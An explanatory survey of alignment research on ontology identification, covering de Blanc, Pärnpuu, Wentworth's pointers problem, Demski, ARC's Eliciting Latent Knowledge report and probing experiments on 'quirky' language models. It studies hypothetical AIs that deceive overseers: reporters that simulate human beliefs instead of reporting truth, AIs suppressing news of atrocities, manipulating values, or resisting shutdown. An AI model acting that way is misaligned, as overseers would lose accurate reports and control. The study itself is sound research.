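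But the old utility function doesn't record why the programmer chose that square. In the four-square corridor, "the right end" and "the fourth square from the left" are the same place. If the programmer had chosen it because it had a charging socket, the procedure would send the agent one square too far, without indicating any uncertainty.

The translation loses a lot of information in the middle of the corridor. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends, but by his figures the new middle square comes back as itself with probability only 0.276, and as one of its neighbours with probability 0.715. If the agent's goal had been to stand on the old second square, the middle square would now be worth about half a point. That value comes from the symmetry of the corridor and is no evidence of what the programmer would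 have wanted.

The procedure chooses φ without using the utility function, so the result is sometimes completely arbitrary. Suppose a model has two states, one where the agent holds a diamond and one where it holds a perfect fake. The agent's sensor gives the same reading for both, and its only actions are to keep the stone or exchange it for the other kind. If the agent moves to a new model with the same structure, one map matches diamond with diamond and another matches diamond with fake, and both get a perfect score of zero. An agent that was almost certain it held the diamond might therefore want to exchange it after the translation.

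De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says he intends it as a first step on the subject. The method assumes that the agent's sensors, actions and time steps stay the same. It isn't practical for large models, and even in the corridor example the search often stopped at inferior answers.

### Changes of detail and changes of context

Discovering an extra square changes a model of the world much less than discovering quantum mechanics does. In his philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that researchers treat several problems as one, though they differ in difficulty and need different methods. He separates changes of detail, where the new model describes the same things in terms of smaller or larger parts, from changes of context, where the setting in which the goal applies has changed.

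Changing a model's level of detail is easiest when there is a *bridge law*, which connects a term in one theory to a term in another. The molecular theory of heat provides one for temperature. An agent that had only dealt with thermometer readings could use it to restate its goal in terms of molecules. De Blanc's agent has a harder task. Pärnpuu thinks that moving to quantum mechanics requires a broader understanding of the new theory.

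Pain is harder to carry over than temperature because different physical states can produce it. Two people who burn their hands may have different patterns of brain activity, and a chimpanzee's will differ from both, yet we would want an agent to recognise pain in all three. So no single bridge law connects pain to a brain state. The agent could look at injuries and behaviour instead, but Pärnpuu warns that behaviour can be misleading about what goes on in a mind.

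He thinks the hardest cases are those in which one general theory replaces another and their concepts have no logical connection. Here he follows the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who held that Newton's and Einstein's theories both describe the motion of the planets well but use concepts that cannot be derived from each other. If so, an agent cannot use logic or further observation to work out what "mass" in the old theory should become in the new one.

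The difficulty must also depend on the goal. An agent that must keep lorries below a certain mass can carry on as before, because the two theories give practically the same mass at the speed of a lorry. The agent would have to make a decision only if its goal concerned things moving close to the speed of light.

When the context changes, an agent may understand its new model perfectly and still not know whether the model should affect its goal. Pärnpuu describes an agent that drives people to work in order to help the local economy. If it learns astrophysics and starts to measure its effect on the whole universe, a single car journey will seem worthless. This agent should ignore the wider setting. But a language program that has only dealt with letters should take punctuation into account when it discovers it, because punctuation changes what sentences mean. An agent can tell the two cases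 apart only by knowing the intention behind the goal.

Pärnpuu also turns de Blanc's corridor into one row of a grid. The agent can still move only left or right along its own row of four squares, but the row above has five. It is no longer obvious where "the right end" is, even though the agent's own row has not changed.

For such cases he suggests that the agent simulate its work with both the old context and the new one, then keep whichever gives the higher success rate. This might work for the language program, whose success depends on how closely its text resembles human writing. But if an agent estimates its own success, the test would favour the model that yields the higher estimate, even if the other is more accurate. Pärnpuu notes that a faulty evaluation may go on producing figures without raising an error.

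Social concepts change with the people who use them. A machine built to protect "persons" in a slave-holding society might have learned from everyone's speech and behaviour that slaves didn't count. That conclusion would have been terrible, even though speech and behaviour are the right evidence for what people mean by the word. A medical system that defines humans as purely biological organisms might likewise harm a patient with artificial parts, and a better model of physics wouldn't correct either mistake.

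### A person's values and what they can know

De Blanc translates between an agent's own old and new models. John Wentworth, who co-wrote *Natural Latents*, posed the problem for two minds in his 2020 Alignment Forum essay *The Pointers Problem*. He considered it the main conceptual barrier to alignment at the time, and thought the difficult part of "pointing at human values" was the pointing.

He represents the person as an ideal reasoner. Their world-model is a network of variables in which some causes affect others, and they choose the action a that maximizes

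E[u(X) given a],

the expected utility of all the variables X according to that world-model. Most of the variables are latent, and, as with the robot's cup goal, the person cares about their actual values and not merely about their own beliefs.

A real person can't calculate the happiness of everyone on Earth, but Wentworth points out that they don't need to. If their utility is a sum of one term for each person, and a decision affects only one person, they need to compare only that person's term under each option, because the other terms stay the same. The world-model similarly fills in details only when they are needed to answer a question. A person can therefore value the happiness of someone in Mumbai whom they will never meet or even think about.

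This makes it hard to say what an AI should learn. People valued things before anyone knew about quantum fields, so the inputs to their values can't be complete physical descriptions of the world. The inputs are high-level things like people and trees, which a person represents as variables in a model. But if the person wants the actual things to go well, these variables have to correspond to something outside the model, and some may not.

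Wentworth gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that merely convinced this person that the ghosts were happy would have failed, but if there are no ghosts, there is no state of the world that it could bring about instead. "Tree" is a better case because trees form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and examining one tells you something about others. Even an alien with a very different world-model could notice this pattern. Wentworth wants a method for determining whether a variable corresponds to anything, and if so, to what.

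The person in Mumbai raises a different difficulty. They may well exist, and the AI may have a good concept of them, but it can't learn from the valuer's behaviour how much the valuer cares about them. If none of my choices affects a stranger, I will make the same choices whether I care about them a great deal or not at all. An AI whose actions do affect the stranger needs to know how much I care.

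Behaviour can't even show that a person values anything beyond their own experience. Let o be everything the person will ever observe, and define a second utility function

v(o, a) = E[u(X) given o and a].

This function depends only on observations and actions. Averaging v over the possible observations gives the expected value of u, so a person who maximized v would behave exactly like one who maximized u. But an AI should treat the two functions differently. Suppose a friend went missing ten years ago. Convincing forged letters from the friend would score highly under v, but they wouldn't help someone who wants the friend to be alive and well.

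We may never find out whether such a wish came true. In a later comment on his essay, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch our names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. We would care whether our names were on it, even though nobody could check after the launch.

### The atrocity that stays out of the pictures

An AI could try to learn a person's values by asking. In Wentworth's example, it shows the person pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The AI doesn't know that the genocide matters, so it doesn't point it out, and the person ranks the world about as high as a peaceful one. Occasionally a picture of a news broadcast shows mass graves, and the person ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that people want to avoid mass graves in the news. It would then suppress the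 reports if that were easier than stopping the killing.

Both the person and the AI could have an adequate concept of a massacre, and the person would condemn this one if they knew of it. But the AI has learned to satisfy the person's estimate of how good the world is, which differs from how good the world actually is by the person's values.

The household robot avoided the same mistake by using its present world-model to judge each action before taking it. So perhaps the AI should describe its available actions and let the person rank them. Hiding an atrocity would then look bad, because the person would know that it was the plan. Wentworth answers that this would work only if the person had unlimited time to think and an accurate world-model that could represent everything the AI might do.

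Suppose the AI proposes lending money to a foreign ministry, and has worked out that the ministry will use it to arm a militia. A person who can't trace all the loan's consequences, or who has mistaken beliefs about the ministry, will rank the proposal highly. The atrocity is now hidden in the loan's consequences instead of outside the photograph's frame. A fuller description would help only if the AI already knew which consequences mattered to the person. Some actions may not fit into the person's model at all. Wentworth's example is someone from before modern science who has to judge a plan involving genetic engineering.

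The expectation in the formula has to use the person's model, even though the AI's predictions are better, because the utility function u is defined only on that model's variables. The AI therefore inherits the person's mistakes. If it used its own model instead, u might have no inputs. We also can't easily measure how wrong the person's model is about the things they value, because good predictions don't show what the model's latent variables stand for.

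One reader objected that an advanced AI will understand English very well, so we can find the right concept in it by describing what we mean. Wentworth replied that understanding isn't enough. Suppose someone trains an AI to maximize how often they press a button, and promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person won't notice until after pressing the button. The reader proposed calling this a separate "motivation problem". Wentworth agreed that getting an AI to follow a specification is a further task, but he counted producing a specification precise enough to train on as part of the pointers problem.

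### Demski's variations

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had used the idea of pointers to values before Wentworth. In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, also on the Alignment Forum, he separates several problems that people had been discussing under the one name:

| Problem | What remains to be settled |
|---|---|
| Amplified values | What it would mean for people to judge options better than they can now |
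| Compressed pointers | How a small amount of information could direct a system to learn human values |
| Identifiability | Which values and beliefs lie behind the behaviour we observe |
| Ontology mismatch | What a person's values amount to in a model without the person's concepts |
| Manipulation | How to stop a system from making people's values easier to satisfy |

Goodhart's law underlies all of them. Demski takes it to mean that a rough approximation to our values is almost never good enough once a system optimizes it. The hidden atrocity is mainly a problem of amplified values. One proposed remedy is a debate between AI systems in front of a human judge, where each has a reason to point out flaws in the other's proposal. This would uncover the militia as long as someone could explain the objection in terms the judge understood.

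Demski cites a result on the identifiability problem by Stuart Armstrong, also an alignment researcher. Suppose that someone always chooses chocolate over liquorice. They may like chocolate and choose well, or hate it and reliably choose the worse option. Both explanations fit every choice. Armstrong showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the second kind, so an AI can end up with exactly the reverse of a person's values. People often infer one another's values correctly, which suggests that they start with assumptions an AI would need to share.

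An AI set to learn the right values might still try to change them. Judging plans by a fixed utility function removes the incentive to use a delusion box. Demski describes a harder case, in which an AI meant to satisfy human values, whatever they turn out to be, finds that it can make people easier to please. It could serve the person as they are at each moment, but its goal would change whenever the person did. If it served the person as they were when they switched it on, it might resist their later attempts to switch it off.

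Demski takes ontology mismatch to be Wentworth's main subject and uses depression as his example. We talk about depression as a single hidden condition that causes several symptoms, but many psychologists think it is a group of phenomena that reinforce one another, with no underlying cause. If people could think of it only in the first way, while an AI had a detailed model of the interacting symptoms and no variable for depression, the AI should be better than us at relieving depression. But merely convincing us that the depression had gone would not help, and if the AI adopted our cruder model, it would lose its advantage.

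Wentworth suggests treating the two models as languages and finding the most faithful translation between them. Demski worries that there may be no good translation, in which case he would like the system to recognise the failure instead of acting on the least bad one. He also doubts that the person being helped has any reason to accept a translation just because it is the closest match.

Demski therefore starts from the person's beliefs. Someone who believes depression exists can also have beliefs about how well others judge it. They might trust a psychiatrist with a prize-winning theory of depression more than they trust themselves, even if they couldn't follow the theory. Demski would have an AI pursue our values using models that, according to our own beliefs, track the things we care about. By the person's own model, the AI's estimate of depression has to rise and fall with the true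 level. Matching the person's estimate is not enough, because the AI could do that by deceiving them.

This explains how a person can defer to a better model without being misled. The result then depends on whether the person can tell a trustworthy expert from one who only seems trustworthy, which is already hard when the expert is a psychiatrist.

### Who decides what a concept becomes

Demski concludes that the person's own preferences, rather than a general rule imposed by researchers, should determine how to translate their concepts. An AI should therefore learn how people form and revise their beliefs as well as what they value. An AI that had our exact values but believed the moon was made of cheese could still make plans that we had good reason to distrust. Demski wants the AI to learn the ways of reasoning that people would endorse on reflection, without copying the mistakes they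 actually make.

Wentworth agrees that some cases need this kind of reflection, but he thinks a general method for finding corresponding variables probably exists. It would have to report an error for a concept like "ghost" instead of returning a wrong answer. He expects such errors to be fairly rare if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. The more often the method fails for things people value, the more the translation has to depend on their preferences about how to do it.

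A review published with Wentworth's essay offers a formal compromise in which the utility function applies to the states of one loose model that never changes and leaves many probabilities open. The agent can consider far more detailed hypotheses, as long as each comes with a map from its own states to the fixed model's states that respects the changes the fixed model allows. De Blanc has to search for a map after the agent changes its model, whereas here each hypothesis already includes one.

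The drawback is that the agent must fit every hypothesis to the fixed model. If the model contains ghosts and doesn't allow for their absence, each hypothesis must count some of its states as happy ghosts. The reviewer also accepts Demski's point that an AI should share the user's initial beliefs, and asks how it could then do better than the user. The proposed answer is that the AI can observe and act in other ways, including by using a computer to test ideas that the user could never work through.

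### When there is nothing to point to

Learning that ghosts don't exist may cause no crisis for many people. They wanted any ghosts to be happy, there aren't any, and they can get on with their lives. Demski therefore makes the example harder by imagining a society in which nearly everyone tries to please the ghosts of their ancestors, and explains honesty, hard work and the wrongness of killing relatives by what the ghosts would want.

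An AI could handle even this if people already knew how they would respond to the news, because it could learn that too. The problem is harder if they don't trust their own response. Demski describes three possibilities. They might drop the ghosts and keep the rules. They might drop everything they had justified by the ghosts, and be left with pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which of their values they would have held anyway and which the belief in ghosts had distorted. An AI that could predict which they would do still wouldn't know which they would endorse after careful thought.

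Another reply is that a concept often has a purpose that remains even if the concept turns out to refer to nothing. Imagine an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls because they want to know whether it is wrong to eat meat. Someone who doesn't believe in souls would help more by answering the underlying question of whether animals can suffer or have interests that count than by just denying that souls exist. Similarly, Pärnpuu describes a devout Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to. If she loses her faith, she may keep the goal and find a new reason for it.

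This reply fits how people usually behave. Most of what someone does for their family doesn't depend on a belief in ghosts, even if they explain it that way. But a single concept can serve several purposes. A person who lights incense for their ancestors may also enjoy the smell, or want to do as their neighbours do. Once the AI's model of the world no longer includes ancestral spirits, what it should do depends on which purpose it is serving. The replacement concept may also be no clearer than the original. Critics of the soul example say that "moral status" and "suffering" are about as confused as "soul", and that we are too confident that our own concepts will last.

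Pärnpuu gives a case in which the purpose is easier to recover. A medieval programmer believes that witches cause disease, and builds a machine that hunts witches and measures its success by how much disease remains. After many killings, the machine finds that the level of disease hasn't changed. Pärnpuu thinks it would be hard to justify a step from witches to bacteria, because no bridge law connects them. But if the programmer's aim was to end disease, no bridge law is needed. The programmer was only mistaken about the means, and the machine can drop the belief about witches as it would any other failed hypothesis. If the programmer wrote "eliminate witches" as the goal itself, the machine has no such reason to stop, and its utility function doesn't record that the point was to make people well.

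## The diamond in the vault: asking a learned model what is there

De Blanc could search for a translation between two models because he had written both out as small tables. The world-model inside a trained neural network is a mass of unlabelled numbers. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether we could train a second system to translate, so that people could question the network in plain English. In its announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, which makes it a form of the pointers problem.

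### The predictor and the reporter

The report imagines a vault full of sensors and machinery, which an AI operates to protect a diamond. The owner can see the room through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery. The AI chooses what to do in three steps:

1. A neural network called the *predictor* takes what the camera has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the video that the camera would show next.
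2. Another model, which has learned from human judgements, scores how good each predicted video would look to a person.
3. The AI searches through many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the best score.

Most of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, so people can judge only the video. One sequence might keep the thieves out, while another might let them swap the diamond for a fake or put a photograph of it in front of the lens. The vault has an image goal, like the first of the three goals for the kitchen robot.

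Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however capable the AI becomes, without people needing ever more sensors to protect a diamond from its own security system. So they look to the predictor rather than to more cameras. If a thief covers the lens with a photograph of a diamond, the predictor must represent the photograph in some way to predict correctly that the camera will still show a diamond. The report doesn't formally define what a network "knows". Roughly, the predictor knows about the photograph if some feature of its computation reliably tracks whether the photograph is there, and that feature improves its predictions.

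The *reporter* is an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If its answers were honest, the owner could reject every plan that got a "no" without understanding how the theft worked.

People can train the reporter only on questions they can answer themselves. They might let a weak AI run the vault, so that any theft or tampering is obvious, label those scenes, and hope the reporter still answers correctly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues think this could work because the predictor already has to represent what is going on, and the most natural way to answer a question may be to read the answer from that representation.

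### Two reporters with the same score

To show how the training could fail, the report assumes for simplicity that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayesian networks, but with different variables. The predictor might have one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. The human might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

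One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, searches the predictor's points for the diamond, works out which of the human's values fits, and answers accordingly. The other is the *human simulator*. It takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, works out what a person would believe after seeing them, and gives that as its answer. They compare as follows:

| Scene | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
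|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond sits on its pedestal | yes | yes | yes |
| A thief carries it out in full view | yes | no | no |
| A thief takes it while the camera shows a flawless fake image | no | no | yes |

Suppose there are 10,000 training scenes and people label them all correctly. Both reporters score 10,000. Training adjusts a network to reduce its errors, and neither reporter makes any, so the score doesn't favour either one. Now suppose that a reflection in the glass fools people in 50 of the scenes. The human simulator reproduces their mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the direct translator drops to 9,950. Labelling errors like these therefore favour the human simulator, which is the wrong reporter.

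Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this argument into a pair of theorems. They call an answer y to a question about a variable Y honest if it is the most probable value according to the AI's own model:

P(Y = y given what the AI observes) ≥ P(Y = y′ given what the AI observes), for every other value y′.

An evaluator rewards the AI for matching the evaluator's best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI could learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, a training method that doesn't favor one equally capable AI over another may still produce an AI that simulates the evaluator.

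In one example, an engineer correctly labels pieces of computer code as working or faulty. An AI that learns from these labels may detect faults, or it may predict what the engineer would say. Both possibilities fit the labels, and they lead to different answers only when somebody submits code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorems assume that the human and the AI describe the world with the same variables, so the problem would remain even if no translation between ontologies were needed. However, they don't show how often it would occur. Real training methods also find some kinds of solution more easily than others. Anyone who wants an honest reporter has to hope that this bias favours one, or find a way to make it do so.

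### Better-informed teachers

The report proceeds as a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a possible situation, however unlikely, where that method would produce a bad reporter.

The builder first looks for labels that don't depend on what an observer can see. A trusted person operates the vault and tries to fool the people watching, then labels the scene with what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find, and the operator uses one of them. An observer who thinks of three others will see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will therefore make mistakes in training, and the direct translator will do better.

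The breaker replies that the reporter could simulate a more thorough observer who checks all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter would also do well in training, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics no human knows.

People could use AI assistants to learn that physics, but learning everything the predictor represents might take too much computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second could take far more computation to train. Alternatively, people might use an automated search to find the model of the world that makes the best predictions, and adopt that model. In the worst case, it would have no variable for diamonds or robbers, and people couldn't use it to label anything except the video. They would again have to find the diamond in an unfamiliar ontology.

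### Penalizing the human simulator

If the right answers can't separate the two reporters, perhaps the way they compute them can. The builder's next idea is to choose the reporter that minimizes

errors on the training questions + a penalty,

where the penalty depends on how the reporter works. When both reporters answer every training question correctly, the one with the smaller penalty wins.

A penalty on complexity could favour the direct translator, which only has to specify how the predictor represents each human concept, over the human simulator, which has to contain an entire model of how a person thinks. But the translator has to grow with the predictor, while the human simulator can stay the same size. Suppose that simulating a person takes 50 million parameters. Translating from a predictor that represents solid objects might take only 2 million, but translating from one that represents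 quantum fields might take 200 million, because the reporter would have to get from fields to atoms to molecules to a diamond. In that second case, the penalty would favour the human simulator.

A penalty on computation time has a better chance. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to reason through what a person would conclude from the whole video, while the translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. This advantage might last as predictors grow, because the translator reuses their work. The breaker answers that the training scenes may not require any difficult reasoning about what people would believe. In that case the simulator's computation time stays fixed, and a big enough predictor makes the translator slower than the simulator. Difficult puzzles don't necessarily help, since both reporters might fail on an encrypted message, for instance. Christiano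 and colleagues admit that someone might design a set of questions on which the translator was reliably faster, and leave this open for further research.

The builder can also use the order in which the predictor works things out. The predictor represents the diamond's position before the video, because it uses the position to produce the video. A reporter that needs the finished video therefore looks suspicious, so the penalty counts all the computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer, plus the reporter's own. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen that rips an hour later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has represented the theft, but the human simulator can't answer until the predictor has worked out whether a person will see the rip.

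In a counterexample to this, a very competent thief first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the thief controls the camera, the owner is certain to go on believing the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A bad reporter could answer "safe" as soon as it could establish either that the diamond will stay or that the owner will think so. It would often finish sooner than the honest reporter, but it would be wrong in the cases that matter, where the diamond is gone and the owner still believes it is safe.

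Others tried to detect the human simulator by its model of human reasoning. A reporter containing such a model should be useful for predicting what people will believe, so training could penalize reporters that help with these predictions. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, the penalty fails because a reporter could contain the model in a scrambled form. It would then be useless for the predictions but still give the human simulator's answers, and it might still be simpler and faster than the translator.

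The breaker needs only one imaginable failure to win, so these counterexamples don't show what training would usually produce. They do show that a good score in training isn't enough reason to trust a reporter. In 2021 Christiano estimated perhaps a 50 per cent chance that a solution exists for even the worst case. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues still had no solution.

### How far a few easy cases can reach

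ARC's report focuses on questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. It leaves aside borderline cases, such as when someone grinds the diamond to dust and leaves the dust in the vault. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, an essay written in response, argues that a general solution would also have to answer much harder questions.

The essay considers an automatic procedure that takes a predictor and a finite set of easy cases, which people have labelled correctly, and produces a reporter. The procedure guarantees that the reporter never wrongly answers "yes", though it may wrongly answer "no". It also guarantees that the reporter answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

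Suppose the easy cases are plans that use only one piece of the vault's machinery, and the new reporter answers "yes, the diamond is safe" for a plan that uses two. By the first guarantee, this answer is correct, so people can add the plan to the easy set, train another predictor, perhaps with different sensors, and run the procedure again. If they can always find a predictor whose computations help with the remaining cases, they can start with a few simple scenes and repeat the procedure until it covers every case.

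According to the essay, this is hard to believe because unfamiliar cases often lead people to change their concepts, and how they change them depends on what they want. Its author recalls a paragliding event that divided pilots into licensed and unlicensed. A very experienced pilot then arrived from another country without a local licence. There were several sensible ways to redraw the categories, and the people there chose one that suited their purposes.

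A procedure that extended a concept to every possible case would have to make many choices like this. If it stopped before reaching such cases, it would have to detect when people would want to change the concept, which also requires knowledge of what they care about. But the labels record only where the diamond was, which leaves open where the information about people's values could have come from. The essay suggests that no such procedure can exist, though its argument here is informal and it doesn't claim a proof. Even a proof wouldn't rule out people studying a network piece by piece and finding its concepts themselves.

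One commenter objected that the meaning of "every case" changes during the argument. At first it covers only cases where the question has a clear answer, but by the end it seems to include cases like the foreign pilot, where people have to decide what the question means. Without those cases, the surprising conclusion is only that the reporter would answer all the clear questions correctly, which is what ARC wanted. Another commenter added that in many scenes the diamond is plainly there or plainly gone, but people can't tell which. The reporter could answer "ambiguous" in the remaining scenes, and the vault could avoid any plan that got this answer.

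That works well for the vault, provided the reporter can recognise an ambiguous case. One reader thought it could do this by noticing when a case differs from its training data. For example, if every licensed pilot in the data was experienced and every unlicensed one was a beginner, the reporter could decline to judge the foreigner.

The author replied with an example in which an operation turns a dog's whole body, down to the molecules, into its mirror image. The dog's organs still work, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. The same operation wouldn't harm a diamond, and turning either one around on the spot would harm neither. So whether a new case is too different depends on what we value about the thing. A designer could tell the reporter to reject all mirror images, but the author expected the same problem to come up in another form.

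Several readers objected that repeating the procedure can't add information, because all the new labels come from the original ones. The author agreed, but replied that the original labels might contain more information than a single step extracts. Someone else imagined two worlds where every easy case has the same answer but one hard case has different answers. A reporter that must never wrongly answer "yes" has to answer "no" to the hard case in both. The author objected that the same reasoning would seem to show that a computer can't learn to tell cats from dogs. But an ordinary image classifier isn't guaranteed never to be wrong, and the two-worlds argument rules out only that guarantee, unless some further assumption makes one of the worlds impossible.

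A weaker guarantee wouldn't be enough for so many repeated steps. One reader imagined a vault with 20 switches, which has about a million possible settings, half of them safe. If the procedure started with 20 known settings, added one at a time and made a mistake once in 1,024 steps, the chance of labelling all the safe settings correctly would be less than one in 10^222. The improvements can also be trivial. In another of the essay's examples, a reporter that classifies Hungarian texts as about astrology or not could improve forever by learning to ignore one more blank space at the end of the text.

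### Language models that answer as Alice or Bob

Experiments can partly answer whether training tends to find the translator. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was Bob. For example, when the task is addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 25 + 31 = 66 and rejects 25 + 31 = 56. Mallen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of two-choice questions and trained eight models on each, producing 96 altered models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

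They then tried to read the correct answers from the models' *activations*, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. A linear *probe* multiplies each activation in one layer by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for "true". In the most demanding test, they trained the probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, with Alice's name in the prompt, and applied them to the hardest quarter, with Bob's.

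The researchers measured success by the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. They compared each probe with a floor, from a probe that had learned Bob's answers, and a ceiling, from one that had learned the correct answers in Alice's prompts:

share of the gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

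On average, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. On questions harder than those in training, the best kind of probe scored just under 0.8, recovering 75 per cent of the gap. It recovered 89 per cent when the questions were no harder than those in training. The hard-question result ranged from 40 to 92 per cent across sets, excluding two where the floor and ceiling were too close for a meaningful figure.

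Mallen and colleagues also built an alarm that flagged unusual probe scores instead of identifying the right answer. It learned what scores were normal from Alice's easy questions. Given one of Bob's hard questions and one of Alice's, it rated Bob's as more unusual about 95 per cent of the time.

A probe trained on Alice's prompts might have learned to track either the truth or the model's upcoming answer, because the two are the same for Alice. They differ when the prompt names Bob, and there the probes mostly tracked the truth. This is encouraging, but it doesn't test the direct translator against the human simulator. Bob is wrong about easy questions too, so the probes' training data had already ruled out his way of answering. A closer test would use someone who answers every easy question correctly and is wrong only on some hard ones. The researchers had also trained each model to give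 correct answers for Alice, whereas the vault's predictor may never have been trained to represent diamonds as people do.

Methods that need no labelled answers would be especially useful where people cannot supply any. One such method looks for a score that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to about one. When trained on all the prompts together, it recovered only 15 per cent of the gap on Bob's hard questions, and a related method recovered 36 per cent. Both still needed some correct answers to determine which end of the scale meant "true".

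### Newer ways of reading activations

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a language model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model must have inferred it. The researchers tried to recover the word with methods that treat the model as a closed box and with methods that read its activations. One activation-based method, the logit lens, converts the activations of a middle layer into words as if the model were about to produce its output there. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. Both the closed-box and the activation-based approaches worked, in what Cywiński and colleagues call a proof of concept.

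Other researchers have trained networks to interpret activations, which is close to what ARC's reporter does. *Split Personality Training* (2026) names two such systems, LatentQA and Activation Oracles, and proposes training a second persona inside the model instead. The persona can draw directly on the model's internal states, which may give it better access to what the model represents. But if people train the persona on answers they have checked, they still need a reason to expect honest answers to the questions they couldn't check.

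None of these tests includes questions that humans cannot check. Mallen and colleagues explain that they needed to know the correct answers to measure how well their probes worked, so they used questions that were hard only compared with the others. Cywiński and colleagues could confirm the secret word because they had chosen it. *MechELK* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to three open language models, likewise counts an answer as a success if it matches the known truth. Its tests include 817 questions on which language models tend to repeat common falsehoods, and a set based on the Alice and Bob models.

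Researchers can come closer by withholding the answers from whoever trains the probe, as Mallen and colleagues did with the hard questions, or by waiting until somebody can check. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers inferred from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Nobody knowingly observed the planet until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position. A reporter could build a record of successes the same way, but the vault's owner has to accept or reject a plan before the AI carries it out.

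## Picking out one flower in a simulation of particles

A living thing is harder to keep track of than a diamond because its atoms and shape change over time. In the 2020 essay *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth imagines a simulation of a garden that includes every molecule. A user draws a boundary around one flower at the start, and a program must then keep track of that flower. At any moment, the program should be able to draw a box around the flower, make a picture of it without the background, and list the particles in it.

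Unlike the vault's owner, the programmer can read everything in this world and knows what each number stands for. It is still difficult to specify which particles make up the flower as it grows, moves and exchanges its matter. Wentworth wants the program to roughly agree with a person about this, though it is allowed to report an error once the flower has rotted away.

### Definitions that lose the flower

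Wentworth goes through several obvious definitions and gives a counterexample to each:

| The flower is... | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| the molecules that were inside the boundary at the start | A flower replaces most of its molecules |
| whatever is inside the original boundary now | The flower may move |
| whatever looks like the original flower | The flower may bloom or wilt, and others may look just like it |
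| one of a group of similar objects | There may be no other flowers in the garden |
| a dense region that connects to the original one through space and time | Someone may dunk the flower in a bucket of water |
| cells with the original flower's DNA | A laboratory method that swells specimens may burst the cells, and it is still the same flower |

One reader thought that image recognition had nearly solved the problem. Wentworth replied that a network trained to recognise flowers can tell a flower from a bucket, but does not single out *this* flower from a similar one beside it. The reader pointed out that commercial systems identify faces that were not in their training data, and that others track people's movements well enough not to confuse twins. That is a fair answer for a real garden with cameras, but these systems learn from many examples, whereas Wentworth's program gets a single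 boundary around a single flower. They also depend on the format of their input, so they would fail if someone rewrote the simulation in terms of quantum physics.

### What still matters at a distance

Wentworth's own proposal uses a definition of abstraction from his earlier essay *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. An *abstraction* of some part of the world is a summary that keeps the information relevant to things far away and drops the rest. An astronomer who wants to predict the sun's path can treat every other star as a single point, because at such distances only a star's total mass and centre of mass matter. Someone planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles can choose a route through Los Angeles without knowing which streets they will take out of San Francisco, as long as they know the motorway and their rough arrival time.

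To apply this to the garden, Wentworth divides the simulation's variables into three sets. X contains the variables inside the flower, Y contains those far away, and Z contains the noisy ones in between, such as the air molecules around the petals. The noise in Z destroys most of the detail in X before it can affect Y. A summary f(X) is good enough if it predicts the distant variables as well as the full details would:

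P(Y given X) = P(Y given f(X)).

Such a summary is useful only if it is much smaller than X. *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a set of Topos Institute slides by Wentworth, gives a numerical example of a summary that small. He breaks down the way two sets of variables vary together into separate patterns and measures the strength of each. The strongest pattern measures about 598,000, the second 121 and the third 0.19, so one or two numbers capture almost everything. He argues that many systems must be like this, since otherwise science wouldn't work as well as it does.

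Wentworth later restated the idea in *Abstractions as Redundant Information*. For example, one can work out how fast a gear is turning from any of many small patches of its metal, then use the speed to predict how the other patches will move. He argues that keeping such repeated information is equivalent to keeping what matters at a distance. Natural latents are a later form of this idea.

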